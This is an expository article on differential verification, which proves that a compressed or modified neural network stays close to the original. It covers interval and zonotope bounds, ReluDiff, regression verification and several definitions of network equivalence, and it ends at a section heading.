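# Differential verification of neural networks: proving that a modified network behaves like the original

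## Neural networks, compression and proofs about all inputs

Differential verification is a family of methods for proving that two closely related neural networks give nearly the same output on every input in a chosen region. The reference network f is the original, and the modified network f' is a version that engineers have made from it, usually to run on a device with less memory or power, or to run in less time. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced the approach for neural networks in *ReluDiff* (2020), where they pointed out that compression techniques come with measurements of accuracy but no formal guarantee.

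Engineers usually accept a compressed network if its accuracy on held-out test data matches the original's within some tolerance. But accuracy is an average, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, used the software ONNX Runtime to convert ResNet 50, a widely used image classifier, to 8-bit integers and compared its labels with the original's on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but the label changed on 4.07% of the images (about 320). The conversion corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. In the remaining hundred or so cases, one wrong label replaced another, which does not affect accuracy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in compressed language models, whose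 answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

Comparing labels input by input is a better test than comparing accuracy, but it does not prove that two networks always agree. When Rane converted the image classifiers at full 32-bit precision, no label changed on any of the 7,854 images. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.04% of images drawn in the same way as the test set would change label. This figure does not cover inputs constructed to cause trouble or inputs from a faulty sensor. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that testing a finite set of inputs cannot guarantee a network's behaviour on the rest, which may include inputs that are common in use. A guarantee for the untested inputs requires an argument about all of them at once.

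### Networks, and three ways to modify them

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx + b, where training has fixed the weight matrix W and the bias vector b. This is the affine step. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result is the output of one neuron. For example, one neuron in a small network from Paulsen and colleagues computes max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) from two inputs x₁ and x₂. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the answer is usually the class with the highest score. Nearly all the difficulty of comparing two networks comes from the ReLUs. Without them, each network would be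 a single affine function, and the comparison would take one matrix subtraction.

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Paulsen and colleagues cut weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers in their experiments, and rounded them to whole numbers in a small example, turning 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ into 2x₁ − 2x₂. Many deployed networks use 8-bit integers, often for intermediate values as well as weights, which adds rounding and clamping inside the network.

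Pruning removes connections that seem unnecessary, which amounts to setting their weights to zero. Retraining continues training from the existing weights, often after pruning, to recover lost accuracy. Rounding changes each weight by a small amount known in advance, while retraining has no such limit and may change every weight.

After any of these operations, the two networks normally still have the same layers, so each neuron of f' has a counterpart in f. When pruning removes whole neurons, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) restores the match by padding the smaller layer with rows of zeros.

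### Computing with sets of inputs

A verification problem has two parts: an input region, usually a box that gives each input a range, and a requirement on the outputs. The region contains infinitely many points (or, on a real machine, far too many to try), so a verifier pushes the whole region through the network at once. At each step it computes a set that contains every value the step can produce. The set may also contain values that the step cannot produce, and it is then an over-approximation. If F is the true operation and F# is its counterpart on sets, the condition for any set A of inputs is

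{F(x) : x in A} ⊆ F#(A)

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states this condition for each operation in a network. When operations that satisfy it are chained, the result still contains every true value, so the final set contains every output the network can give on the region. If everything in that set meets the requirement, every real output does too, which completes the proof.

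The simplest sets are intervals, and their arithmetic takes three rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- k · [a, b] = [ka, kb] for k ≥ 0, with the ends swapped for k < 0
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Subtraction causes trouble when the two intervals depend on the same input. Paulsen and colleagues show this with a reference network f(x) = 2.1x and a modified network f'(x) = 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The output of f lies in [−2.1, 2.1] and that of f' in [−2, 2]. The subtraction rule then gives, for f' − f,

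[−2, 2] − [−2.1, 2.1] = [−4.1, 4.1]

To reach 4.1, f' would have to receive x = 1 while f received x = −1. Both networks always receive the same x, but the two intervals no longer reflect this.

Symbolic bounds preserve the fact that both networks receive the same input x. The verifier leaves x in the expressions and substitutes its range, [−1, 1], only at the end, so that f'(x) − f(x) = 2x − 2.1x = −0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. This range is exact and 41 times narrower than the one from interval subtraction. The method stays exact for a longer chain of affine steps, because a linear expression in the inputs remains linear after each step.

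### Why ReLU spoils the exact answer

Now let each function end in a ReLU, so that f(x) = max(0, 2.1x) and f'(x) = max(0, 2x). Both outputs are zero for negative x, and the difference is still −0.1x for positive x. The true range of f' − f is therefore [−0.1, 0], so the two functions agree more closely than they did without the ReLU.

The symbolic calculation still gets worse. No single linear expression equals max(0, 2x) on all of [−1, 1], because 2x is wrong for negative x and 0 is wrong for positive x. The simplest safe choice is to drop x and use the numerical ranges, [0, 2] for f' and [0, 2.1] for f. Subtracting the second range from the first then gives [−2.1, 2].

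Whether this happens depends on the neuron and the region. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input keeps one sign over the whole region, and unstable if the sign can change. A stable neuron is linear over the region, because it either passes its input through or outputs zero everywhere, so nothing is lost. In the small network from Paulsen and colleagues, x₁ ranges over [4, 6] and x₂ over [1, 5]. One neuron receives 1.1x₁ + x₂, which lies between 5.4 and 11.6, so it is stable. Its neighbour receives 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, which lies between −2.9 and 9.3, so it is unstable.

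In deeper layers, the verifier can use only the bounds it has computed for each neuron's input. If those bounds are too wide, they can straddle zero even though the true input never changes sign, and the verifier must then treat a stable neuron as unstable. This adds error that widens the bounds of the next layer, where the same thing can happen again.

Splitting the input region into smaller parts can tighten the bounds. In the example, splitting [−1, 1] at zero makes both ReLUs stable on each half, so the symbolic bounds are exact again. However, there are now two problems to solve, and a large network may need many splits.

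### Zonotopes

A less drastic remedy is to keep a linear expression for the unstable neuron and add a term for the error. Zonotopes do this. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1:

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

The smallest value is c minus the sum of the absolute weights, and the largest is c plus that sum. An affine step maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.

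The gain over intervals comes from variables shared by several values. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of two output scores, 2 + e₁ and 4 + e₁ + e₂. As intervals they are [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. Subtracting the first expression from the second cancels e₁ and leaves 2 + e₂, which is at least 1, so the second score is always higher.

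For an unstable ReLU the verifier needs a relaxation, a simpler shape that encloses the bent graph of the function. Suppose the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, and let λ = u / (u − l). The graph of ReLU lies between two parallel lines, λz below and λ(z − l) above. The zonotope follows the line midway between them and uses a new variable e to cover the gap:

ReLU(z) → λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)e

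For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] this gives λ = 0.5 and the expression

0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e, with e in [−1, 1]

At x = 1 the expression allows any value from 0.5 to 1, though the true output is 1. At x = 0 it allows 0 to 0.5, though the true output is 0. At x = −1 it allows negative values down to −0.5, which no ReLU can produce. Every unstable neuron adds one such variable, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also notes, so the error and the size of the expressions grow with the number of unstable neurons.

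The smallest convex region around the graph is a triangle, which on [−1, 1] has half the area of the zonotope's strip. Albarghouthi describes how to compute with such shapes, called polyhedra, but finding their bounds requires solving linear programs, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum. Singh and colleagues describe managing this trade-off between precision and computation as the main task of a verifier's designer.

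The two-function example shows how far zonotopes get. Applied to each function separately, the relaxation gives x + 0.5 + 0.5e₁ for f' and 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525e₂ for f. Their difference is

−0.05x − 0.025 + 0.5e₁ − 0.525e₂

and it ranges from −1.1 to 1.05.

| Bound on f' − f for x in [−1, 1] | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −4.1 to 4.1 | −2.1 to 2 |
| Symbolic bounds, dropping x at an unstable ReLU | −0.1 to 0.1 | −2.1 to 2 |
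| Separate zonotopes | −0.1 to 0.1 | −1.1 to 1.05 |
| True range | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |

The zonotopes keep part of the dependence on x and roughly halve the range. Most of the remaining range comes from the relaxation errors e₁ and e₂. Both are determined by the same x and are almost equal at every x, but the calculation treats them as independent and adds them up. Differential methods avoid much of this excess by bounding the difference between paired neurons directly.

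### What a failed check means

Suppose f' and f must differ by less than 0.5. They do, since the true difference never exceeds 0.1 in size. The zonotope calculation still cannot prove it, because the computed bound on the difference allows −1.1, which is outside the tolerance. This is a false alarm, since no input produces a difference that large.

A verifier can also identify the input that produces the value −1.1, which is x = 1, with e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1. At x = 1, the two functions return 2 and 2.1, a difference of −0.1. So x = 1 is a spurious counterexample, an input presented as proof that the networks disagree when they in fact agree on it.

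A spurious counterexample rules out only one input as a violation, so other inputs in the region may still violate the requirement. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a small network. The first check fails, and the counterexample it returns is spurious. The verifier then splits the problem, and after a second round of splitting it finds an input that does violate the requirement.

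A checker is sound if it proves a property only when the property holds, and complete if it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A checker that over-approximates is sound, but its false alarms make it incomplete. Complete methods exist for ReLU networks. One approach encodes the network exactly as logical constraints and passes them to a solver, but Zhang and colleagues note that this can be very slow on large networks. Singh and colleagues add that the standard robustness problem for ReLU networks, whether small changes to an input can alter the label, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

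A verifier can easily become unsound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. It reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range is an under-approximation because the search may have missed more extreme outputs, and the tool's description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

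Most tools return one of three verdicts. The ReluDiff tool reports "verified" when its computed difference bound lies within the tolerance. If the bound is too wide, the tool runs both networks on a fixed number of sample inputs and reports "falsified" only if their outputs differ by more than the tolerance on one of those inputs. Otherwise it splits the input region and tries again, and it reports "unknown" if time runs out first. With a tool built this way, "unknown" covers both networks that agree within the tolerance but could not be verified and networks with a real disagreement that the tool failed to find. An "unknown" verdict therefore does not show that the networks differ.

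*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct verdict earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150 points. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers then ran through the network. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Those eight had between 1 and 955 such failures each, and the developer of the tool with 955 blamed a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Even when a tool's algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can contain mistakes.

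### Two recurring benchmarks

Much of the research uses two sets of networks. The first is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each takes 5 inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores 5 possible manoeuvres. The manoeuvre with the lowest score is the advice. The second set consists of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, so each network takes 784 inputs and scores 10 classes.

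"All inputs" means something different for ACAS Xu and MNIST. An ACAS Xu region can be a broad range of flight situations, such as all those in which the intruder is distant and slow. An MNIST region is normally a small neighbourhood of one test image. Paulsen and colleagues let every pixel shift by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, or let three randomly chosen pixels take any value while the other 781 stayed fixed. A proof for such a region covers an immense number of images, but they are all close to one picture of a digit, so the same digit in another person's handwriting will usually fall outside the region.

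## Comparing two versions of a program, and then of a network

When programmers change working code, they need to know whether the program still behaves as it did. They usually check this by regression testing, which means running both versions on a stored set of inputs and comparing the outputs. Like comparing two classifiers on test images, this covers only the inputs that someone tried. From the late 1990s, several groups looked for ways to prove properties of two versions of a program at once. Paulsen and colleagues took the term "differential verification" from this field.

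### Checking each translation

A compiler translates a program from one language into another. In principle one can prove that a compiler translates every program correctly, but the proof is very hard and must be redone after even a minor revision of the compiler. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each finished translation instead. Their tool compares the source program with the generated code and produces either a proof, which a small separate program then checks, or a counterexample in which the two behave differently.

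The proof must establish refinement, which means that every run of the generated code, restricted to the variables an outsider can observe, matches a possible run of the source. Pnueli and colleagues demonstrated this on a translation into C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to inputs. Their example program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so its output might begin 3, 2, 1, 5, 4.

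The two programs are hard to align because the SIGNAL program completes each step at once, while the C code needs several instructions, and the states between those instructions have no counterpart in the source. The solution was to compare the programs only at one location in the C loop, where all the variables have their final values for that step. Finding such a location and the matching variables usually takes human ingenuity, but a tool could do it here because this compiler always generates loops with the same structure.

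Network compression fits this pattern well. A quantization tool is a kind of translator, and differential verification checks one compressed network that the tool produced, not the tool itself.

### The old version as the specification

Compiler writers know what counts as a correct translation, but most programs have no written specification. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin argue that writing one can be as hard as writing the code, and propose using the previous version instead. The user lists pairs of expressions, one from each version, that should always have equal values. The tool then merges the two programs and tries to prove that the expressions in each pair are always equal. If it finds a counterexample, the user must decide whether the difference is a bug or an intended change.

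The method aligns the two versions by pairing each function in the old one with a function in the new one. If a paired function has not changed, the checker can replace both copies with the same uninterpreted function, a placeholder assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. This is meant to make the work of a proof depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the program.

Functions that call themselves need an extra step, which Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, supplied. Their rule works like a proof by induction: assume that the inner calls of the two functions agree, and prove from this that the outer calls agree. Veitsman (2016), in *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, illustrates it with two versions of a function on nonnegative whole numbers. Without the C syntax, they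 are:

- gcd1(a, b): if b = 0, return a; otherwise return gcd1(b, a mod b)
- gcd2(a, b): if b > 0, return gcd2(b, a mod b); otherwise return a

Here "a mod b" is the remainder when a is divided by b. To compare the two, replace both inner calls with the same uninterpreted function U. There are two cases:

- If b = 0, both versions return a.
- If b > 0, both versions return U(b, a mod b). U receives the same inputs in each version, so its outputs are equal too.

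The inner calls also receive nonnegative numbers, so the assumption covers them. The two functions therefore return the same value whenever both finish.

Both functions compute the greatest common divisor of a and b, but the proof doesn't use this fact. If both returned a + 1 when b = 0, the same proof would work even though both functions would be wrong. The proof does depend on the range of inputs, because for a = 5 and b = −1, gcd1 returns −1 and gcd2 returns 5.

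Godlin and Strichman call this property partial equivalence because it covers only runs in which both programs finish. They give a separate rule for proving that one program finishes exactly when the other does. Feed-forward networks always finish, so this rule is unnecessary for them.

The induction rule can also fail on equal functions if they make different recursive calls for the same input. Veitsman gives the example of two factorial functions, one stopping at n = 1 and the other at n = 0. For n = 1, the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 · U(0). The checker has replaced the function with a placeholder, U, so it can't use the fact that U(0) is really 1, and it raises a false alarm. In another pair, both functions add up the numbers from 1 to n, but one handles two numbers per call and the other handles one. For n = 3, the checker has to compare 3 + 2 + U(1) with 3 + U(2), and it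 cannot show that they are equal.

### Asking only whether the new version is worse

SymDiff, a tool from Microsoft Research, also pairs the functions of two programs and tries to prove that each pair gives equal outputs for equal inputs. It works on an intermediate language called Boogie, so it can compare programs in any language that can be translated into Boogie. Veitsman notes that SymDiff's users can replace equality with another relation, for example that one function's output is never larger than the other's.

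Relations other than equivalence are useful because most software changes alter behaviour in some way, including some that programmers describe as tidying, as Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Differential Assertion Checking*. They compared sample device drivers for Windows Vista with the Windows 7 versions, in which 31 procedures had different code. SymDiff failed to prove equivalence for 15 procedures.

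Differential assertion checking therefore proves something weaker. An assertion is a condition that must hold at a certain point in a program, for example that a pointer is not null (a null pointer refers to no valid memory). The new version has a differential error if there is an input on which the old version can satisfy all its assertions while the new one violates an assertion. If no such input exists, the new version is relatively correct. To check this, the tool gives each version a flag, ok, which turns false when an assertion fails. It then runs both versions from the same starting state and tries to prove

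ok(old) ⇒ ok(new)

One of the examples is a function that copies a string into a buffer. Before copying each character, the buggy version reads it and then checks whether there is room for it, while the corrected version checks first. Proving the corrected version safe on its own requires defining the bounds of every buffer, stating how they relate to the size argument, and describing where the pointers can be on each pass through the loop. The relative proof needs none of these steps. It introduces an arbitrary predicate Valid, asserts Valid(p) before every use of a pointer p, and shows that the corrected version uses only addresses that the buggy version also uses. With the roles reversed, the proof fails and the tool finds the bug. When the size is 0, the buggy version reads an address that the corrected one never accesses.

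Differential checking uses the same idea to suppress warnings. In one test program, a programmer had changed a single comparison from "greater than 1" to "greater than or equal to 1". Analysing the new function alone produced a warning at every use of one pointer, because a caller might pass in null. Differential checking removed these warnings because the old function used the pointer in the same way, so any input that made the new function fail there would also have made the old one fail.

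The ordinary check for null pointers gave warnings for 110 of 127 modified versions of seven C programs, while the differential check gave warnings for 50. Adding assumptions about the procedures being called, which Lahiri and colleagues describe as unsound, reduced that number to 22. They confirmed that two of the remaining warnings pointed to real bugs caused by the change. In all these runs the tool followed each loop only twice, so even the check labelled "sound" could miss an error that needs more repetitions.

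However, the method also suppresses real bugs that the old version already had, and it can add false alarms. One Windows driver produced a warning only under the differential check, because the two versions called a procedure with different inputs and the tool had to allow for the possibility that the old call succeeded and the new one failed.

### Merging the two programs

Regression verification and differential assertion checking both turn a question about two programs into a question about one merged program. Barthe, Crespo and Kunz (2013) describe the general form, which they call a product program. It soundly abstracts the behaviour of both originals, so existing verifiers can prove a relation between them by proving an ordinary property of the product.

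How the product arranges the two programs matters a great deal. The simplest arrangement runs one program and then the other. Lahiri and colleagues use two loops to show the problem with this. The old loop reads positions 0 to MAX of an array, and the new loop stops one position earlier. If the verifier processes the whole old loop first, it has to carry forward a complete description of what happened, namely that every position from 0 to MAX was valid. It also has to describe the range of the new loop's counter.

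If the verifier relates the loops pass by pass, it needs much less. It only has to know that the two counters are equal at the start of each pass and that the new loop has not failed unless the old one has. These facts hardly depend on what the loops do, so a tool can guess them. Lahiri and colleagues' tool proposes simple relations between matching variables, such as "equal" or "no greater than", and discards those it cannot prove. On seven small examples of bug fixes, the tool found every fact the proofs needed in six, and a person had to add one fact in the seventh.

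### Do the same reasons apply to networks?

The case for comparing two versions of a program depends on three premises: the old version can be trusted, the new version is similar to it, and the parts they share cancel out. All three premises change when the programs are neural networks.

Paulsen and colleagues treat the original network as an "oracle", meaning that they assume its answers are correct, as earlier work did with the old version of a program. Differential verification does not test this assumption. If f misreads a digit, a proof that f' gives nearly the same scores shows only that f' comes close to making the same mistake. But a separate proof about f can carry over to f'. If someone has proved that f(x) is below 14 everywhere in the region, and f' differs from f by less than 1 there, then f'(x) is below 15. Without such a proof, confidence in f rests on test data.

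Relative correctness would avoid some of this problem by ignoring inputs on which f is already wrong. But it needs assertions to define "wrong", and most inputs to a classifier have no recorded right answer. Network verifiers therefore usually compare outputs directly. In Rane's 8-bit test, such a comparison counts even the 102 corrected errors as disagreements.

The two networks are similar in a different way from two versions of a program. A typical software change leaves most of the text untouched, so a checker can replace whole functions with placeholders, called uninterpreted functions. Rounding changes nearly every weight, so there may be no unchanged layer to replace. Even an unchanged layer would be little help after an earlier layer has changed, because its inputs may differ between the two networks. An uninterpreted function U gives equal outputs for equal inputs, but this doesn't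 tell the checker how U(2) compares with U(2.001).

Two versions of a network are usually easy to align, which is a big advantage over programs. Each neuron already has a counterpart, and each layer runs once, in a fixed order, so problems like those of the mismatched factorial functions do not arise. The assumption that the two versions are similar is weaker after retraining, because retraining does not limit how far a weight can move.

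Cancellation is only partial. If two programs pass equal values to identical functions, the results are equal, and this remains true however many functions follow. Small differences can grow. A difference of 0.1 that passes through a connection with weight 3 becomes 0.3, and the next layer can enlarge it again while its own rounded weights add a new difference. Exact equality is therefore normally out of reach, and a tolerance takes its place. The property that Paulsen and colleagues set out to prove is

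|f'(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the input region

To prove that a modified network behaves like the original, a checker has to calculate how large the differences between them can become. The uninterpreted functions used in regression verification cannot do this. Software verification had already dealt with similar changes. *Differential and cross-version program verification* (Lahiri, 2015) lists approximations that give up accuracy for efficiency among the changes that programmers need to check.

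### The product network

The network counterpart of a product program is a single network that computes f' − f. For networks with one hidden layer, write

f(x) = V · ReLU(Wx + b)

f'(x) = V' · ReLU(W'x + b')

The product network feeds the same x to both hidden layers, which sit side by side, and its last layer subtracts one result from the other:

V' · ReLU(W'x + b') − V · ReLU(Wx + b)

Deeper networks work the same way, with no connections between the two halves until the end. The property is now just that one network's output stays between −ε and ε, which a general verifier can try to prove.

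Paulsen and colleagues built such networks to compare ReluDiff with ReluVal and DeepPoly, two leading general verifiers of the time. ReluVal computes symbolic intervals and splits the input region when the intervals are too wide. DeepPoly keeps linear lower and upper bounds for each neuron and does not split the region.

Merging the networks helped only a little. In a small two-input example with rounded weights, using ReluVal to compute each network's output range separately and then subtracting gave a range for the difference about 49 wide. Keeping the shared inputs in symbolic form until the final subtraction narrowed it to about 40, which was still far too wide to be useful.

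### Comparing a network with itself

Paulsen and colleagues then tried the easiest case, a product network built from two copies of the same network. The true difference is zero for every input, and they tested whether each tool could prove that it was smaller than ε. ReluDiff succeeded in less than a second, however small they made ε. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly could not prove it, and more time would not have helped, because it had no way to refine its first answer.

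The cause is again the unstable ReLU. If both copies compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, ReluVal replaces each output with the interval [0, 1] and no longer tracks how it depends on x, so subtracting the outputs gives [−1, 1].

Linear bounds keep the dependence on x, but for this neuron they may only confine each output to the range from 0 to 0.5x + 0.5. At x = 1, these bounds allow one copy to output 1 and the other 0, so the computed difference again runs from −1 to 1. A product program that runs one program after the other has the same problem, because the verifier describes each program separately and compares the descriptions only at the end.

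A split at x = 0 would remove the error here, but splitting takes much more computation when there are more inputs. The points where a neuron switches on or off form a surface through the input region, and every box that the surface crosses still contains an unstable neuron. Suppose there are five inputs and a verifier cuts each input's range into 100 parts. A flat surface at right angles to one of the input axes would cross 100⁴ boxes, or 100 million. A smaller ε requires more, smaller boxes. A complete method would eventually reach an answer, but it can take a very long time.

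ReluDiff avoids the problem by also tracking, layer by layer, the difference between each neuron and the corresponding neuron in the other network. For two identical networks, that difference starts at zero and stays there through every layer, so one pass is enough.

The test exposes this weakness well, but it is poor evidence of how well a tool will do on compressed networks. No verifier is needed to show that two identical files describe the same function, and this is the most favourable case possible for ReluDiff because there is no difference to grow. Paulsen and colleagues do not name the network or the input region, so the running times are hard to compare with any others. The result is now mainly of historical interest because general verifiers have gained tighter bounds and better ways of splitting since ReluVal (2018) and DeepPoly (2019).

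## What it means for two networks to behave alike

For a network with a single output, the condition |f'(x) − f(x)| < ε fully defines what it means for the modified network f' to behave like the original f. Most networks have several outputs, and their users may care about the scores, the label with the highest score, or the labels on most but not all inputs. Two networks can agree in one of these ways but not another.

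### Scores within a tolerance

Write fᵢ(x) for the score that f gives to class i. The two networks are ε-equivalent if

|f'ᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| < ε for every output i and every x in the input region

This definition uses the largest difference in any single score (the L∞ norm). *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) also allows the sum of the absolute differences (L1) or the Euclidean distance (L2). How strict a given ε is depends on the norm. If ten scores are each off by 0.1, the largest difference is 0.1, the Euclidean distance is about 0.32 and the sum is 1.

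Tolerances add up when an engineer modifies a network more than once. Suppose someone prunes f to get f', quantizes f' to get f'', and proves each step with ε = 0.5. It follows only that f'' differs from f by less than 1, which may exceed the original tolerance of 0.5. Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that approximate "equivalences" like this one need not carry over from step to step, whereas exact equality and equality of labels do.

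A weaker version of the property bounds the difference in one chosen output k and ignores the rest:

|f'ₖ(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every x in the input region

Paulsen and Wang (2020) state the goal of NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff, as |f'(x) − f(x)| < ε, but Teuber and colleagues found that the tool's code checks only one output, usually the one for the predicted class. A change in scores from (5, 3) to (5.1, 9) would pass this check with ε = 0.2, even though the second score has moved by 6 and the label has changed.

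The two versions also give different results on real networks. Teuber and colleagues prepared test cases from pruned ACAS Xu networks with ε = 0.05 and discarded those in which the networks violated the property at the centre of the region. This left 338 cases for the one-output version and 306 for the full one. In 32 cases, therefore, the networks differed by more than ε at the centre, but only in outputs that NeuroDiff doesn't check. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with those of tools that check every output, and Teuber and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which their own tool also checked only one.

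### Equal labels

Two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class:

argmax f'(x) = argmax f(x) for every x in the input region

Here argmax is the class with the highest score. ACAS Xu selects the class with the lowest score, so the definition uses the minimum instead. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) consider ε-equivalence particularly suitable for regression, where the output is the quantity the user wants, and Top-1 equivalence especially useful for classification. Both properties are hard to decide in general.

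Neither property implies the other. If f gives the scores (1.00, 0.99) and f' gives (0.99, 1.00), each score has moved by only 0.01, but the label is different. If f gives (10, 0) and f' gives (100, 0), the label is the same, but one score has moved by 90.

Whether a large change in scores matters when the label stays the same depends on what happens to the scores next. Many classifiers convert them into confidences with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores:

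softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The scores (2, 0) give the top class a confidence of 0.88, while (20, 0) give it almost exactly 1. Software that refers the decision to a person whenever confidence is below 0.9 would do so only for (2, 0), even though the label is the same in both cases. The scores (1, 0) and (101, 100) give identical confidences, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but a check for ε-equivalence would reject this pair of outputs unless ε were more than 100.

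The definition also needs a rule for classes that tie for the top score. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give a tie to the class with the lower number. Teuber and colleagues, in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, instead require every class that shares the top score in f to have the top score in f' as well. If f gives (1, 1) and f' gives (1.01, 1), class 1 wins both times under the tie-breaking rule, but the second definition is violated because class 2 no longer has the top score. Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define a stronger property, top-k equivalence, which requires the k highest-scoring classes to be the same and in the same order.

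### How large a lead keeps the label

Although ε-equivalence doesn't guarantee equal labels, it does so wherever f prefers its chosen class by a wide enough margin. Suppose f gives its highest score to class i, and let j be any other class. The lead of i over j is fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) in the reference network and f'ᵢ(x) − f'ⱼ(x) in the modified one. The change in the lead can be regrouped by class:

[f'ᵢ(x) − f'ⱼ(x)] − [fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)] = [f'ᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)] − [f'ⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x)]

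If no score changes by more than ε, the lead of one score over another changes by at most 2ε. So if the top score in f leads every other score by more than 2ε, it is still the highest in f', and the label stays the same.

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls by ε while its rival rises by ε. For example, if the scores change from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the lead goes from 0.01 to −0.01. If both scores rise by ε, the lead doesn't change. Separate bounds on the scores don't show whether they move together or in opposite directions, so the factor of 2 is often larger than necessary.

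*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves the same bound and uses it to transfer a result from a pruned network to the original. Suppose that, for every input in a box around some image, the correct class leads by at least 0.5 in the pruned network and no score differs by more than 0.2 between the two networks. The correct class then leads by at least 0.1 throughout the box in the original network. The paper works in this direction because the pruned network is easier to analyse, but the same argument applies from f to f'.

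### Leaving out some of the inputs

Labels are most likely to change where f has only a narrow lead. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring equal labels only where the reference network is confident. For a confidence threshold c of at least 0.5, the property is

argmax f'(x) = argmax f(x) for every x in the input region at which some class has softmax confidence of at least c in f

The property does not depend on the confidence of f'. If f chooses a class with confidence 0.95 and f' chooses the same class with confidence 0.51, the networks agree. The property is therefore neither symmetric nor transitive, unlike plain Top-1 equivalence. A further modification f'' could change the label at this input, and a comparison of f'' with f' at c = 0.9 would not detect this change, because the confidence of f' is below the threshold there. The property also holds trivially if f never reaches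 the threshold in the region.

A confidence threshold translates into a lead. If one class has confidence of at least c, every other class has at most 1 − c. The ratio of two softmax confidences is the exponential of the difference between the scores, so the lead over every other class is at least

ln(c / (1 − c))

For c = 0.9, this lead is about 2.2. By the 2ε argument, a proof of ε-equivalence also proves equal labels at every confident input if 2ε is no larger than the lead. Teuber and colleagues use ε = 1 in their MNIST experiments, which is small enough for any c of 0.89 or more.

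Another way to relax a property is to let it fail on a small part of the region. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, require the scores to be close on at least a share γ of the inputs, measured by volume. For a region X and networks with one output, there must be a subset C of X such that

volume(C) / volume(X) ≥ γ, and |f'(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in C

The "confidence level" γ is unrelated to softmax confidence. The argument for the relaxation is that a strict check does not measure how common disagreements are. A compressed network that deviates too far on 0.5% of inputs fails ε-equivalence, just as one that deviates too far on 10% does.

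But volume is a poor guide to how often users will see the networks disagree. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image can take any value, nearly all of the region is visual noise, and images of digits fill only a tiny part of it. Two networks could agree on 99.9% of that volume and still disagree on every digit. Volume is more informative when all inputs in the region are about equally likely.

A small example separates these properties. Let x range over [0, 1], and let each network score two classes, A and B:

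- f(x) = (2.1x, 1)
- f'(x) = (2x, 1)

The only change is that 2.1 has become 2. The reference network switches from B to A at x = 1/2.1, or about 0.476, and the modified network switches at x = 0.5.

| Property on [0, 1] | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | Yes, for any ε above 0.1 |
| Difference bound on the score of B alone | Yes, for any ε above 0 |
| Top-1 equivalence | No, the labels differ between 0.476 and 0.5 |
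| Top-1 equivalence where f has confidence of at least c | Yes, for c of 0.513 or more |
| Scores within 0.05 on a share γ of the region | Yes, for γ up to 50% |
| Equal labels on a share γ of the region | Yes, for γ up to about 97.6% |

### Accuracy, robustness and two runs of one network

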